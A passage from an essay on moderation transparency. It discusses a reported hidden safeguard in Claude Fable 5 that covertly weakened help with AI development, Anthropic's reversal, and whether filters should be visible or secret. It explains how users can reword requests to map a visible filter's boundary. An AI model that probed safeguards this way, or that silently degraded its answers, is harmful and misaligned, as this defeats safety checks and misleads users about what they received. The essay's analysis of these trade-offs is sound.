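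The Act is less helpful to people whose questions a chatbot refuses to answer. Article 17 covers restrictions on content that users of a hosting service provide, which doesn't obviously include a chatbot's refusal. So whether the chemist gets an explanation depends largely on what the AI company chooses to offer.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, users were notified if its biology or cybersecurity safeguards had passed their request to a weaker model. But according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that another safeguard would deliberately weaken Fable 5's help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect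 about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose research access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, saying Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

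Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction. It apologised and said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

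Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it. It said an invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives, and so was quicker to release. This argument is reasonable, since someone who sees every fallback can reword a request until it gets through, learning a little more about the boundary with each attempt. To withstand this, the filter has to block some harmless requests that are close to the forbidden ones. Anthropic therefore warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

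But users can't help find a hidden filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly flags a request and the user gets a deliberately weakened answer, they will probably blame the model's ability or their own prompt, and won't complain. They may also rely on the answer. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 can do AI development could publish a result that is too low without knowing why. A refusal at least lets the user try another model.

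### How much to keep secret

An operator can keep the exact boundary secret and still tell people when it has blocked or weakened something, and it can name the category or clause without revealing a score. "Clause 1" is more useful than 0.97 to a member who wants to appeal, because it identifies the issue to argue about. It also gives less help to attackers. An attacker who sees the score fall from 0.97 to 0.93 after a rewording learns that the rewording helped, but one who sees the same clause number twice learns only that neither version worked.

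The health forum has little reason to keep anything secret except its scores. A seller who is told that clause 1 blocked an advert learns nothing that wasn't already clear from the published policy, and an advert that gets through does limited harm. For chemical weapons, just knowing which clause blocked a request might help an attacker work out which part to disguise. Anthropic could reasonably give the chemist a notice, a broad category and a way to appeal, and keep the rest confidential.

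Even where secrecy is justified, an independent auditor can test the filter, as US government researchers did with Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. An auditor with similar access could publish error rates for each clause of the policy without publishing the test cases. The chemist would still need someone at Anthropic who could review the blocked question and let it through.
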